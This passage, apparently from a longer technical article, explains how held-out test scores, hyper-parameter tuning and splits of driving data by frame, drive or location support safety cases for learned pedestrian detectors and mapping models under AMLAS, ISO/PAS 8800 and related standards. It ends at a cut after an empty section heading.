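# Generalisation checks and hyper-parameter tuning as safety evidence for learned driving functions

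## Held-out tests, hyper-parameters and safety cases

A learned driving function is vehicle software that developers build by fitting a statistical model to examples instead of writing out rules. A detector that finds pedestrians in camera images is a typical case. No document specifies what a pedestrian looks like in pixels. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) explain in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* that representative data sets take the place of the detailed specification engineers would have for ordinary software. Developers therefore judge such a detector mostly by counting its mistakes on held-out images, which played no part in building it.

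Safety engineers would like to use that count as evidence in a safety case. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021), the University of York's guidance for learned components, defines a safety case as a "structured argument, supported by a body of evidence" that a system is safe for one stated use in one stated environment. Most of the difficulty lies in justifying the step from a count of mistakes on stored images to a claim about a moving car.

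### Fitting a pedestrian detector

The developers start with images from a vehicle's camera. A high-definition colour frame contains more than six million numbers, so the software usually shrinks or crops it first. People then label the images by drawing a box around every pedestrian. Labelling takes care because some pedestrians, such as one half hidden by a parked van, have no obvious position. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a rule that defines a pedestrian's position as the point of the body closest to the roadway.

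Supervised learning is the search for a function *f* that turns an image *x* into something close to its label *y*. The function is usually a neural network, and its behaviour depends on its weights, the adjustable numbers inside it, of which there may be millions. A loss function scores how far the output for one image lies from the label. Training adjusts the weights to bring the loss down. The standard method picks a labelled example at random, works out which small change to the weights would reduce the loss on that example fastest, takes a step in that direction, and repeats:

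$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta \,\nabla \mathrm{loss}(f_{w_t}(x_i),\, y_i)$$

Here $w_t$ is the weights after *t* steps, and the gradient $\nabla$ gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest. The size of the step depends on the learning rate $\eta$, which someone has to choose before training. This makes $\eta$ a hyper-parameter, a setting that comes from outside the training procedure. Other hyper-parameters include the size of the network and the detection threshold, which is the confidence score above which the detector reports a pedestrian. Lowering the threshold reduces missed pedestrians but increases false alarms, without changing the weights.

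Developers rarely get the hyper-parameters right first time. Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, in *Sufficiency of the learning process*, describe the usual loop. Developers fit the weights on part of the training data, assess the model on the remainder, adjust the hyper-parameters and repeat, often many times, and they may move data between the two parts. The training algorithm uses only one part in a given round, but the developers' decisions draw on both.

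Developers usually train a model on a different loss from the one they care about. A count of errors is hard to minimise by small steps, and Hardt and Recht (2021) note in their machine learning textbook, *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions*, that minimising it exactly is computationally intractable even for very simple models. Developers therefore train on a smoother substitute and count errors when they test. For a pedestrian detector, the natural count gives a loss of 1 for each real pedestrian the detector misses and 0 for each one it reports. The average of that loss is the miss rate. It leaves out false alarms, and a detector that reports a pedestrian everywhere misses nobody, so any sensible requirement on misses also needs a limit on false alarms. In a worked example about stop signs, Paterson and colleagues set that limit at less than 1% of frames.

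### True error and test error

Labelled images come from somewhere: particular cars, cameras, routes, months and annotators. Call that whole process the source. The true error of a detector *f* is its expected loss over the source, the average it would settle to if the source went on producing cases for ever:

$$R(f) = \mathbb{E}\big(\mathrm{loss}(f(X),\, Y)\big)$$

where *X* and *Y* are the image and label of a random case. Nobody can compute this, since nobody has all the cases. What the developers can compute is the average loss over a finite sample *S* of *n* labelled cases. When *S* is a test set, that average is the test error:

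$$R_S(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathrm{loss}(f(x_i),\, y_i)$$

The case for held-out testing rests on a short calculation that links the two. Suppose the developers have finished with *f* before it meets the sample, and nothing about the sample influenced them. Then *f* is a constant as far as the sample is concerned. Each test case is a draw from the source, so its expected loss is $R(f)$ by definition, and an average of quantities that all have the same expectation has that expectation too:

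$$\mathbb{E}_S\big(R_S(f)\big) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{E}\big(\mathrm{loss}(f(x_i),\, y_i)\big) = R(f)$$

The test error is an unbiased estimate of the true error, which means that overestimates and underestimates would cancel over many repetitions of the test. A single test can still be some way off, and confidence intervals indicate how far off it is likely to be. Unbiasedness does not require the test cases to be independent of each other. If the test set were a thousand nearly identical frames from one randomly chosen street corner, the estimate would still be unbiased, but any single result would be close to worthless.

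Two conditions do the work, and both are easy to break.

The test sample has to be independent of development. If the developers used *S* to fit *f*, or to choose it from among several candidates, then *f* depends on *S* and the last step of the calculation fails. In the extreme case, a detector that has stored the labelled images scores perfectly on them whatever its true error. In milder cases, called leakage, information about the test cases reaches the model or its developers before the test. A developer who sees a test score, changes the threshold and tests again has let the sample influence the model, even though no test image entered the training set.

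The independence condition guards against overfitting. A model overfits when it captures peculiarities of the data used to build it, so that it performs better on those data than on new cases. Generalisation is performance on cases that played no part in building the model, and Hardt and Recht call the difference $R(f) - R_S(f)$, where *S* is the training set, the generalisation gap. Their textbook gives two results for one type of network trained on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small pictures in ten classes. Trained normally, the network classified all 50,000 training images correctly and about 89% of new ones. When random labels replaced the real ones, training still drove the loss on the training images to zero, but the error on new images rose to 90%, the rate expected from guessing among ten classes. The same reasoning applies to road scenes, though they differ from small pictures: a model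 with a perfect training score may be good or useless, and only testing it on new cases can show which.

The other condition is that the test cases come from the same source over which $R(f)$ is defined, because the true error depends on the source. Hardt and Recht write that generalisation in the textbook sense concerns more data from the same source and is "decidedly *not* about doing well on data from other sources". Suppose a detector misses 4% of pedestrians in clear weather and 30% in fog, and one pedestrian in twenty on the road appears in fog. Its miss rate on the road is then 5.3%. On a test set in which half the pedestrians are in fog, its expected miss rate is 17%. Both figures are correct, since each is the true error over a different source.

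This matters more in safety work than in ordinary machine learning, because safety testers often depart from the everyday mix of conditions on purpose. Paterson and colleagues expect the final test data to over-represent realistic but difficult cases, and they want the people who collect it to think like adversaries. This is a good way to find faults, but the overall score then no longer estimates the error in everyday driving unless the team records the conditions of each image and re-weights the results by how often those conditions occur.

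### Names for the data sets

Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson (2019) warn in *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* that "validation" in machine learning means the frequent checks developers make on their own model during training to calibrate it. In software engineering, it means an independent assessment of whether a system meets its users' needs. A safety assessor who reads that a team validated a detector on 2,000 pedestrians could easily mistake tuning for an independent check. The word "verification" is also confusing, since Hawkins and colleagues use it for the data that many machine-learning papers would call the test set.

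| Machine-learning name | What it is for | Name in AMLAS |
|---|---|---|
| Training set | Fitting the weights | Development data |
| Validation set | Comparing candidate models and choosing hyper-parameters | Development data |
| Internal test set | The developers' own check on candidate models after building them | Internal test data |
| Final test set | Measuring the model once it is fixed; developers have no access before then | Verification data |

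Developers do not train on the internal test set, so it is held-out data for the first model they try. But Hawkins and colleagues describe development as a cycle in which the team builds and tests many models to find the best one. Once the team has used the internal test scores to choose a model, that model's score no longer meets the independence condition. Only the final test set still meets it, and only if nobody has looked at it.

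Standards differ in how they use these names. The statements on *Data* in the Australian government's standard for AI systems class the training, validation and test sets all as "development data". A supplier following that standard and one following AMLAS could both write that a score comes from development data and mean different things. It is safer to ask who had access to the data, and when.

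### From a score to the road

In this invented example, a team is building a camera-based pedestrian detector, and the safety requirement is a miss rate of at most 7%. The team chooses hyper-parameters using a validation set of 2,000 sightings, where a sighting is one labelled pedestrian in one image. Someone outside the team keeps a final test set of another 2,000 sightings until the model is fixed. The 7% has a precedent in AMLAS, where an illustrative requirement sets a minimum accuracy of 0.93 for identifying any person present in a defined area.

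On the final test set, 7% is 140 missed sightings, and each miss moves the score by 0.05 of a percentage point. If the detector misses fewer than 140, the team has to make three inferences to turn that result into a claim about the car.

1. From the test score to the true error on the source that the team sampled. The requirement concerns the miss rate over all the pedestrians that the source could produce, while the team has counted misses among 2,000 of them. The inference depends on the independence of the test and on the size of the sample. A score just under the limit is weak evidence that the true miss rate is under it too.

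2. From that source to the conditions of use. Engineers describe those conditions in an operational design domain (ODD), a statement of where and when the driving function is meant to work: the types of road, speeds, weather, light and so on. The recorded drives may cover the ODD badly. Hawkins and colleagues discuss JAAD, an open data set of road scenes with pedestrians, as development data for a detector. Its pedestrians show an extensive range of poses, but the range of crossing types is limited, and a team that relied on it might have to justify using it for roads with other crossings. The ODD itself may also be incomplete, and Paterson and colleagues describe how to assure its completeness as a matter of ongoing research.

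3. From model error to vehicle behaviour. A miss rate counts every miss alike, and the road does not. Hawkins and colleagues point out that misreading a 40 mph sign as 30 mph has less impact on safety than misreading it as 70 mph. The link between a missed frame and a collision also runs through the tracking software, the planner and the brakes.

Linking model error to vehicle behaviour takes a lot of engineering, as the stop-sign example of Paterson and colleagues shows. They start with a tolerable number of missed signs per 1,000 miles, perhaps set by comparison with a careful human driver. They divide this by the number of signs the car should encounter in that distance to get a tolerable probability of missing any one sign. The camera captures many frames as the car approaches a sign, so the frame rate and the logic of the decision software determine how many of those frames need a correct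 detection. The car's speed and worst-case braking determine how far from the sign those detections must be made. The resulting requirement is to detect the sign, in its correct location, in 95% of the frames captured within 80 metres of it. If any of the assumptions behind this figure is wrong, the car can still run a stop sign even when its detector meets the requirement.

The same issue arises with the invented 7% miss rate. It could mean that every pedestrian goes undetected in about one frame in fourteen, in which case the tracking software can probably bridge the gaps. It could also mean that one pedestrian in fourteen goes undetected in every frame, and the car may then hit that person.

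More test images only make the score a better estimate of the true error. Twenty thousand sightings from the same dry streets would let us estimate the miss rate on those streets precisely, but they would still include no snow, like the first two thousand.

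## What standards and guidance ask the tests to show

A team that wants to put test results in a safety case has several texts to follow, most of them voluntary. In AMLAS, Hawkins and colleagues specify which result should support which claim. They lay out the safety case as a tree, in which a broad claim about the component splits into narrower claims until a document can support each one directly. Every claim has a label, such as G4.2, where G stands for goal and 4 for the stage of the process.

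### Claims and documents in AMLAS

AMLAS has six stages. The team settles the safety requirements in the first two, and stages 3 to 5 cover data, learning and verification.

In stage 3 the team writes requirements for its data and then produces the development, internal test and verification sets. The data should match the conditions of use, cover the expected variations, carry accurate labels and contain enough of each kind of case. The number of combinations to cover grows quickly. For a system that recognises 43 road signs, Hawkins and colleagues consider seven times of day, seven kinds of weather and eight degrees of occlusion, which makes 16,856 combinations. For a detector with pedestrians as its only class, the same grid would have 392 cells. The invented team's 2,000 final test sightings would average about five per cell, but they would be spread unevenly. Under AMLAS, the team should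 identify the gaps that most practical systems will have and explain why they are tolerable.

In stage 4 the developers train candidate models and keep a model development log, where they should justify every key decision, including changes to hyper-parameters. In one sample entry, the developers set a classification threshold to keep false positives on the development data below a given number. After training, the developers run each candidate on the internal test data and write up the results.

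In Stage 5, people who are "sufficiently independent" of development test the selected model on the verification data and log what they did, including how they kept the data from the developers. Hawkins and colleagues want the data kept secret because a developer who knows which image the model fails on can add it to the training set and find a model that gets that image right but may still fail on similar ones. They want more independence for more critical models, up to separate teams or organisations, but they set no minimum.

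| Claim | What the team asserts | Supporting document |
|---|---|---|
| G4.2 | The selected model meets the safety requirements on the internal test data | Internal test results |
| G4.6 | The model's parameters are appropriate for the safety requirements | Model development log |
| G4.7 | The development process was appropriate | Model development log |
| G5.2 | Verification was independent of development | Verification log |
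| G5.3 | The model meets the safety requirement on the verification data | Verification results |

G4.2 and G5.3 rest on measurements, while G4.6 and G4.7 rest on the developers' written reasons. An assessor can check that those reasons exist and make sense, but cannot tell from them whether the chosen settings will work on new images. The word "parameters" in G4.6 is a little confusing, because in machine learning it usually means the weights. Stage 4 tunes hyper-parameters, so an assessor should expect the evidence for G4.6 to cover those.

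G5.3 is worth little without G5.2. If the developers have seen the verification images, a pass may only mean that they fixed those images.

Under AMLAS, a team can support a requirement with testing, mathematical proof or both. Proofs are currently of little use for camera images. Hawkins and colleagues point out that a network may provably give the same answer for one image when its pixel values change by less than 0.06, but that the user learns very little from this about how the network handles rain.

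The guidance has been revised at least once since the first version of February 2021, as the University of York's *AMLAS Tool V1 User guide* (2022) refers to a version 1.1. The university's web page for the method, the Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, links to completed cases, including one for a pedestrian emergency braking system. In their 2025 journal version, Paterson and colleagues keep the five claims in the table but make two changes that affect testing.

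The journal version has a separate claim, G5.9, that the test data are sufficient to verify the intent of the requirement in the operating context. In the 2021 text, the team explained in the verification log why its test data were sufficient. Making this a separate claim makes it harder to skip. If the car will drive at night but all the verification images show daylight, G5.9 would fail even if the detector passed on every image.

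The other change is that, according to Paterson and colleagues, verification data need not be balanced or complete, because testers should favour difficult cases. Under the 2021 text, the team checks all three data sets for both properties. Paterson and colleagues' argument about data still covers all three sets and includes both properties, so a team using it should state which requirement applies to which set.

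### The internal test set does two jobs

Developers following AMLAS do not train on the internal test data, but they use them to pick a model. In one example from Hawkins and colleagues, the developers also look through the internal test images that the model got wrong, notice that bright sunlight causes many of the failures, and collect more sunlit images. This is sensible engineering, but it also fits the guidance's description of leakage, which is giving the development process a view of the internal test data.

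The same data also have to show that the chosen model is good enough. Suppose the invented team has an internal test set of 2,000 sightings and a candidate whose true miss rate is 7.5%, slightly worse than the 7% limit. By luck, that candidate will miss 140 sightings or fewer about 21% of the time and appear to pass. If the team has ten such candidates and their scores vary independently, the chance that at least one passes is

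$$1 - 0.79^{10} \approx 0.9$$

Real candidates are tested on the same images and tend to fail on the same ones, so the chance would be lower than 90%, though still higher than for a single candidate. The team then selects the model that passed by luck. Its internal test results support G4.2 as AMLAS asks, even though the detector breaches the requirement.

Paterson and colleagues expect development to go much like this. In their stop-sign example, the team trains a large number of models, which all differ because training is partly random. It uses the internal test data to find the models that satisfy the requirements, then chooses among them by their balance of misses and false alarms. Because the team selects the model using its results on these data, those results tend to overstate its performance. AMLAS requires a justification that the internal results are good enough to support G4.2,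 and that justification would be a good place to state how many candidates the team tried.

The verification data avoid this problem only the first time they are used. If the model fails, the team returns to an earlier stage, and its next model is no longer independent of the verification result.

### ISO standards for road vehicles

Car makers had two safety standards before anyone wrote one for AI. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) summarises ISO 26262, the functional safety standard, as dealing with systematic faults and random hardware faults in a vehicle's electrical and electronic systems. ISO 21448, published in 2022, deals with hazards that come from the limits of a function that is working as designed, such as a pedestrian detector missing someone when nothing has broken.

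ISO 21448 classifies driving scenarios by whether the team knows about them and whether they are hazardous. The team can test the known hazardous scenarios directly. It has to search for the unknown ones, for example through long road trials or varied simulations, and then argue that the remaining risk is below a target. The standard sets no universal target, so the team must justify its own. A held-out test helps somewhat, because a random sample of drives may contain a dangerous scene that nobody had thought of, but it cannot reveal a scene that the cameras never recorded.

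ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), extends ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to AI. According to its introduction, AI has too many uses, and changes too fast, for "detailed requirements" on how to reach an acceptably low level of risk. The document instead offers principles for building an argument specific to each project. It sets no maximum miss rate for pedestrian detectors, for example, so a team that needs one has to derive it.

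The specification sets out a life cycle for data sets that runs from requirements through design, implementation, verification, validation and maintenance. Here "dataset validation" is an activity that a team carries out on a data set, and is unrelated to a validation set. According to *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026), the life cycle is meant to find shortcomings in the data that could affect safety. The same paper describes testing the whole AI system and its components, including the processing before and after the model. For the invented detector, this would include the step that shrinks the camera image and any filtering of the model's output.

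*Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025), by engineers at the chip maker Qualcomm who set out to follow ISO/PAS 8800, describes the split more concretely. The data is divided into training and test subsets, often with another subset for choosing models and hyper-parameters. Developers could easily use a single test subset for both their regular checks and the final measurement. A team that wants the protection of AMLAS would have to divide that subset and hide one part from the developers.

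Hyper-parameters are less prominent in the specification. In the August 2024 draft, ISO listed hyper-parameter tuning among "training safety measures" in an informative annex, which gives advice but imposes no requirements.

Leaving the number to the project is reasonable only if the project has a way to find it. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025), which builds on ISO/PAS 8800, objects that the specification assumes someone has already broken down the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into error rates for the AI component. The paper argues that nobody can take this for granted in level 3 systems, which drive themselves under certain conditions but may ask the driver to take over. If that is right, a team could follow the guidance on data and testing carefully and still have no good reason for choosing 7% over 3%.

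### Supplier assessments and the law

Many car makers also use Automotive SPICE to judge how their suppliers work. Version 4.0, which the German car industry association VDA published in 2023, added processes for machine learning. Under MLE.3, which covers training, the supplier specifies how it will train and validate the model, including how it will optimise hyper-parameters, and creates the data set for training and validation. Under MLE.4, which covers testing, it specifies the test scenarios, how often each should appear in the test set, the expected results and the criteria for ending the test.

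The MLE.4 process in Automotive SPICE forbids training on the test set. That rule alone does not stop developers from adjusting the model after seeing test scores, so it gives less protection than hidden verification data. MLE.4 also requires the supplier to test both the trained model and the version it will deploy. This is useful because engineers often compress a network to fit the car's computer, and compression can change its errors. Automotive SPICE sets no acceptable error rate. It is not law, but a customer's contract may require a supplier to follow it.

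Legal duties come mainly through type approval, the official permission a manufacturer needs before selling a vehicle model. UN Regulation No. 157 covers automated lane keeping, and the EU's Implementing Regulation 2022/1426 covers fully automated vehicles. Both concentrate on the vehicle's behaviour and the manufacturer's safety management. The manufacturer has to show that the vehicle copes with specified traffic situations and submit its safety documentation to an audit. The EU regulation gives an indicative limit of one death per ten million hours of operation. Neither regulation sets a maximum miss rate for a learned detector or requires a hidden test set. An auditor may well ask for the detector's test results, but the manufacturer decides what maximum miss rate to defend.

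The EU's AI Act of 2024 contains rules on training, validation and testing data for high-risk systems, but they do not apply directly to vehicles that go through EU type approval. The Commission must take them into account when it writes later vehicle legislation.

The word "shall" can therefore mislead a reader who moves between these texts. It creates a legal duty in a regulation, but Hawkins and colleagues use it in AMLAS to mark a required element of voluntary guidance.

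### Fixing the pass rule before the test

None of these texts gives the number, so the team has to choose it, along with the metric and the rule for deciding whether the model has passed. The timing of that choice matters. Suppose the final test of the invented detector ends with 132 misses in 2,000 sightings, and 44 of the misses are among the 400 sightings at night. The detector missed 6.6% of all sightings but 11% of those at night, so whether it met the 7% requirement depends on whether the requirement applies only to the overall rate or also to the night rate.

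| Pass rule | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| At most 7% missed overall | 6.6% | Pass |
| At most 7% missed by day and at most 7% by night | 5.5% by day, 11% by night | Fail |
| Upper limit of a one-sided 95% confidence interval at most 7% | About 7.6% | Fail |

An engineer could defend any of these rules before the test, but a team under pressure to ship will favour the first one after seeing the results. Choosing a rule at that point gives the detector extra chances to pass, much as choosing among ten candidates does. Lowering the detection threshold after the final test has the same effect.

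The choice of metric can also give the team some latitude. Paterson and colleagues turn their stop-sign requirements into a mean average precision of at least 0.90, a standard score for object detectors that combines misses, false alarms and the accuracy of the boxes. The score summarises performance over a range of detection thresholds, but the car will use only one. Two detectors with the same score could therefore miss very different numbers of signs on the road. Paterson and colleagues do require the team to show that 0.90 is strict enough to satisfy the original requirements, and without that step the score is little evidence of safety. Hawkins and colleagues had already warned against relying too heavily on a single measure.

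AMLAS puts the safety requirements in stage 2, before the team generates its data. ISO/PAS 8800 likewise places the design of metrics and thresholds in the clause on deriving requirements, well before the clause on testing. But AMLAS is iterative, so if no candidate passes on the internal test data, the team may go back and revise the requirement after seeing the results. Better brakes or a second sensor could justify a looser limit for the camera, but an 8% miss rate in the best model could not.

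AMLAS also allows testers to collect more verification data when a result is inconclusive. This is often right, but a team that extends the test only after bad results, and stops as soon as the score falls below 7%, gives the detector extra chances to pass. Before anyone runs the model on the final test set, the verification log should contain a dated entry with the metric, the detection threshold, the pass rule and when the team may add data.

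## Dividing driving data into training, validation and test sets

A pass rule means little unless the test images are new to the model. This is hard to arrange with driving data because a car's camera records long runs of nearly identical images, and the car repeatedly drives the same streets. Even if a team puts each image in only one set, it may still test the detector on scenes that are, in effect, in its training data.

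### Why driving images are not independent

Neighbouring frames are the most obvious problem. In nuScenes, a public data set from Boston and Singapore, the labelled frames come at two per second. A car travelling at 30 km/h moves about four metres between them, and a car waiting at a junction does not move at all. Suppose a developer pools all the frames and sends a random 80% to training and 20% to the test set. A test frame inside a clip has two neighbours, and each of them lands in the test set with probability 0.2. The chance that at least one neighbour is in training is

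$$1 - 0.2^2 = 0.96$$

so about 96% of these test frames have an adjacent frame in the training set. For people the overlap is worse. A pedestrian who stays in view for three seconds, at ten frames per second, produces 30 sightings, and some of them will almost certainly be in training. A detector could then score well by recognising one particular red coat.

Frames from different drives can still show the same street. Lilja, Fu and colleagues point out in *Localization Is All You Evaluate* (2023, revised 2024) that the thousand clips in nuScenes cover only about 5 km². Argoverse 2, another public set of a thousand clips, covers 17 km² across six American cities.

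Images from one vehicle also share a camera position, a lens and any dirt on it. Poh, Rösch and Stiller (2026), in *Don't Test Where You Trained*, traced one odd result to about ten drives by a single vehicle in Singapore. The result disappeared when they excluded those drives. Labellers also have habits, such as where they end the box around a half-hidden pedestrian. If the same people label the training and test images, reproducing their habits raises a model's test score. Lilja and colleagues note that a model can draw a lane divider that no camera sees, and mention as a possible reason that it has learned how annotators usually draw dividers.

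### What each kind of split can show

Developers can deal with these links by keeping every image from a larger unit, such as a drive or a neighbourhood, in the same set. Larger units support broader claims but require more data.

| Unit kept together | What a good test score can support | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Frame | The detector works on other frames from the same drives | No data lost, but the claim is useless on the road |
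| Drive | It works on new drives, mostly over the same streets | Little data lost, though the sets are harder to balance |
| Date | It works on later drives, mostly over the same streets | The newest drives are unavailable for training |
| Location | It works on new streets in the same cities | The team has to cut or drop drives that cross a boundary |
| City | It works in a city absent from training | A whole city's data, and the result depends on which city |

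The right unit for splitting the data depends on where the car will go. For a shuttle that follows one fixed route, new drives along that route are the cases that matter, so a split by date would be sensible. A detector used in private cars will meet streets that nobody on the team has driven, and a score from familiar streets doesn't measure how well it will work there. The right split also depends on the task. In their KITScenes data set, Schwarzkopf, Immel and colleagues (2026), in *The Road Ahead in Autonomous Driving*, keep scenes that overlap with the training data out of the mapping test but allow them in tests for other tasks, such as depth estimation.

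Larger units are also harder to balance. Abbaspour and colleagues describe stratified splitting, which gives the training and test sets similar proportions of each label and attribute, but this is easier with single frames than with whole neighbourhoods. Lilja and colleagues drew their regions by hand, aiming for 70% training, 15% validation and 15% test data, with a similar mix of residential, commercial and industrial areas in each set. If a nuScenes clip crossed a boundary, they cut it in two. When Poh and colleagues divided another driving data set by location, Las Vegas's share of the test scenes rose from a third to more than half.

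Keeping the old split and deleting the test images that overlap with training can remove most of the test set. In the data set that Poh and colleagues studied, this would have left about 1,260 of 12,146 test scenes.

Splitting the data by city leaves the least for training. If a team has data from three cities and holds back one for validation and one for the final test, it can train on only one. Cross-validation lets the team use each city for both training and validation by training several models, holding out a different city each time and averaging the scores. This works well for comparing designs, but every city used this way influences the developers' choices, so the final test still needs a separate city.

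### Online mapping on familiar streets

Much of the evidence about location comes from online mapping, in which a model maps the road around the car from its current sensor data. The map shows lane dividers, road boundaries and pedestrian crossings as lines, usually over an area of 60 by 30 metres. The method is meant for places where the car has no stored map, so its performance on new streets matters most.

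Lilja and colleagues measured the distance from each validation and test sample to the nearest training sample. In nuScenes, 79% of validation samples and 86% of test samples were within 5 m of a training sample. In Argoverse 2, the figures were 45% and 42%. Both data sets keep all frames from a clip in the same set, which is a reasonable precaution for vehicle detection, but separate clips recorded at the same place can show the same lane markings. They then divided the data by location, which cut the overlap to about 1% in nuScenes and to zero in Argoverse 2, and retrained several published models.

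Their metric is mean average precision (mAP), the score from the stop-sign example, adapted from boxes to lines. A predicted line counts as correct if its Chamfer distance from a real line of the same kind, roughly the average gap between the two, is below a threshold $\tau$. For each kind of line, the score is the mean of the average precision, $\mathrm{AP}_\tau$, at three such distances in metres:

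$$\mathrm{mAP} = \frac{1}{3}\left(\mathrm{AP}_{0.5} + \mathrm{AP}_{1.0} + \mathrm{AP}_{1.5}\right)$$

The headline figure is the average over dividers, boundaries and crossings, and a perfect map would score 100. The scores for MapTRv2, one of the strongest models in the study, were:

| Data set | Original test set | New streets, same cities | City-wise average |
|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes | 72.7 | 26.2 | 21.4 |
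| Argoverse 2 | 65.3 | 55.2 | 45.5 |

MapTRv2 lost almost two thirds of its score on nuScenes, with the largest drop on pedestrian crossings, from 69.8 to 14.8. Its drop on Argoverse 2 was smaller, possibly because that dataset covers a larger area and has almost four times as many samples. *SDTagNet* (2025) independently reports Argoverse 2 scores that are 15 to 20 points higher on the original split than on a location-separated one.

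In the city-wise column, the nuScenes figure of 21.4 measures performance in new districts rather than a new city, because both rounds of cross-validation kept Boston and part of Singapore in training. The Argoverse 2 rounds held out whole cities, and MapTRv2 scored between 40.5 and 48.8 depending on which ones. A single held-out city would therefore have been an unreliable guide to performance in another.

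Each split had its own test set, so some of the drop could come from harder streets, but several details suggest that familiarity was the main cause. Models trained on the original split drew road edges that were completely hidden in the images, though they used only the current frame. Poh and colleagues later removed the difference between test sets by comparing models on the same scenes, which neither model had trained on. They measured overlap between the predicted and real maps, where 1 is a perfect match. For lane centre lines, one model scored 0.34 after training on the original split and 0.12 after training on the location-separated one. The version trained on the original split also drew parts of the road that no camera could see about as well as the visible parts.

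#### More frames, or more streets?

A leaky split can mislead a team about which changes are worth making. Developers normally train on the two labelled nuScenes frames per second, but map labels also exist for the frames in between. Lilja and colleagues used these to train MapTRv2 on four times as many samples, with about the same number of training steps. Its validation score rose by 24.9 points on the original split, from 61.5 to 86.4, but by at most 0.7 points on the location-separated split. The extra frames mostly gave the model closer matches to validation frames from streets already in its training data.

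Data from new streets helped more than extra frames from old drives. When Lilja and colleagues added the validation regions to the training data, which increased the number of samples by about a fifth, MapTRv2's score on the new test set rose by 2.5 points. A team that relied on the original split would have spent its budget on the extra frames instead.

The models ranked mostly the same on the new splits. MapTRv2 stayed ahead of its predecessor MapTR on both data sets, although on Argoverse 2 StreamMapNet moved from just behind MapTR to ahead of it. Conclusions about design changed more. The original MapTR experiments had supported one way of converting camera features into a view from above, but on the new nuScenes split it came last of three, by up to two points. Training MapTRv2 to estimate depth as a side task had added 3.2 points on the original nuScenes split, but it made no significant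 difference on the new nuScenes split and none at all on the new Argoverse 2 split.

Lilja and colleagues tried other learning rates and penalties on large weights for MapTRv2 on the new nuScenes split. The scores stayed within about a point of each other, and the original hyper-parameters did as well as any. This is reassuring for one model, but it doesn't show that settings chosen on a leaky validation set are generally safe.

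### Scores inside and outside the training area

A team can get a first idea of the problem without retraining anything. In *AerialFusionMapNet*, Lengerer, Pechinger and colleagues (2026) took models that combine the car's cameras with aerial photographs, already trained on the original nuScenes split, and grouped the validation scenes by how much of their area the training data covered. The table gives the mAP for each group, with the number of samples in brackets.

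| Share of area covered by training data | 60 × 30 m map | 100 × 50 m map |
|---|---|---|
| At least 80% | 87.2 (5,295) | 90.1 (5,536) |
| Between 20% and 80% | 62.8 (441) | 36.1 (281) |
| At most 20% | 54.0 (283) | 39.3 (202) |
| All scenes | 84.4 (6,019) | 87.5 (6,019) |

The weak results lower the overall scores only slightly, because about nine in ten samples come from inside the training area. The size of the gap is less certain than it appears in the table. A nuScenes clip has about 40 labelled frames, so the scores outside the training area are based on roughly seven clips for the smaller map and five for the larger. Aerial photographs also make the problem worse than it would be for cameras alone, because the model receives the same photograph of a street in training and in testing. Still, 54.0 is very close to the 54.7 that Lengerer and colleagues obtained for the smaller map when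 they trained and tested on separate locations.

Researchers now commonly report results on location-separated data, where scores are much lower. On such a split of nuScenes, *D2HDMap* (Shon, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2026) reports 44.8 mAP for its own method, which uses stored lane paths, and 29.9 for MapTRv2. The original split is still used. *ReSMap* (2026) reports a score of 84.9 on it for comparison with earlier work, but warns that the overlap may exaggerate generalisation.

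### Does object detection suffer too?

*MapLightning* (2026) keeps the original nuScenes split for object detection on the grounds that overlap matters less for moving objects than for fixed road features. This argument is reasonable, because remembering a street is less useful for detecting pedestrians, who move. But a detector also has to deal with the background. It could learn that one particular statue is not a person, and then raise false alarms at statues in the next town.

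Poh and colleagues trained and tested SparseDrive, a driving model that detects objects and draws maps, on both kinds of nuScenes split. On the location-separated data, its detection score fell from 41.8 to 32.8 mAP, a loss of about a fifth, and its mapping score fell from 55.1 to 22.3. The test scenes differed between the splits, so the drop in detection may partly reflect harder scenes. The detection score is also an average over all object classes, so it does not measure how often the model misses pedestrians.

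Their experiments on planning are better controlled. They use NAVSIMv1, a benchmark that scores a model's planned path for safety, progress and comfort on a scale up to 100. In its original split, 89.6% of test scenes lie within 4 m of a training scene. Poh and colleagues trained each planner on that split and again on a location-separated one, then ran both versions on 7,941 scenes that neither had trained on. The three planners with cameras or other sensors scored 3.4 to 6.1 points lower after training on the location-separated split, while a planner with no view of the road scored only 1.5 points lower.

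For a planner called DiffusionDrive, the gap was 6.9 points where an original training drive had passed within 5 m in the same direction, and 0.7 points elsewhere. On scenes the original version had trained on, the gap was about 7 points. Keeping whole drives apart had therefore removed almost none of the advantage, because other drives had covered the same streets.

Löwens, Funke and Condurache (2026), in *Driving on Memory*, got a different result. They removed Pittsburgh from the training data of DrivoR, a camera-based planner, and tested it on Pittsburgh scenes. Its score rose from 39.0 to 42.7, when it should have dropped if the planner had relied on remembered streets. Their test included artificial views from positions off the recorded path. Poh and colleagues repeated the experiment on recorded scenes with two other planners, which lost about 11 points in Pittsburgh. Both findings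 can be right, since the models and scenes differ, and Poh and colleagues leave open whether memory of a place helps with artificial views.

Another experiment by Löwens and colleagues bears more directly on pedestrians. They replaced DrivoR's camera input with stored features from earlier drives at the same place. Without any input from current traffic, this version still scored 91.1 on NAVSIMv1, against 93.7 with cameras. In a simulator test with extra road users added to the scene, it scored only 28.1, against 53.8 with cameras. The stored features help with the shape of the road, but much less with a person who has just stepped into it. On this evidence, location overlap probably inflates a pedestrian detector's test score less than a mapping model's. None of these studies measures the difference, so a team has to check its own data.

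### Auditing a split

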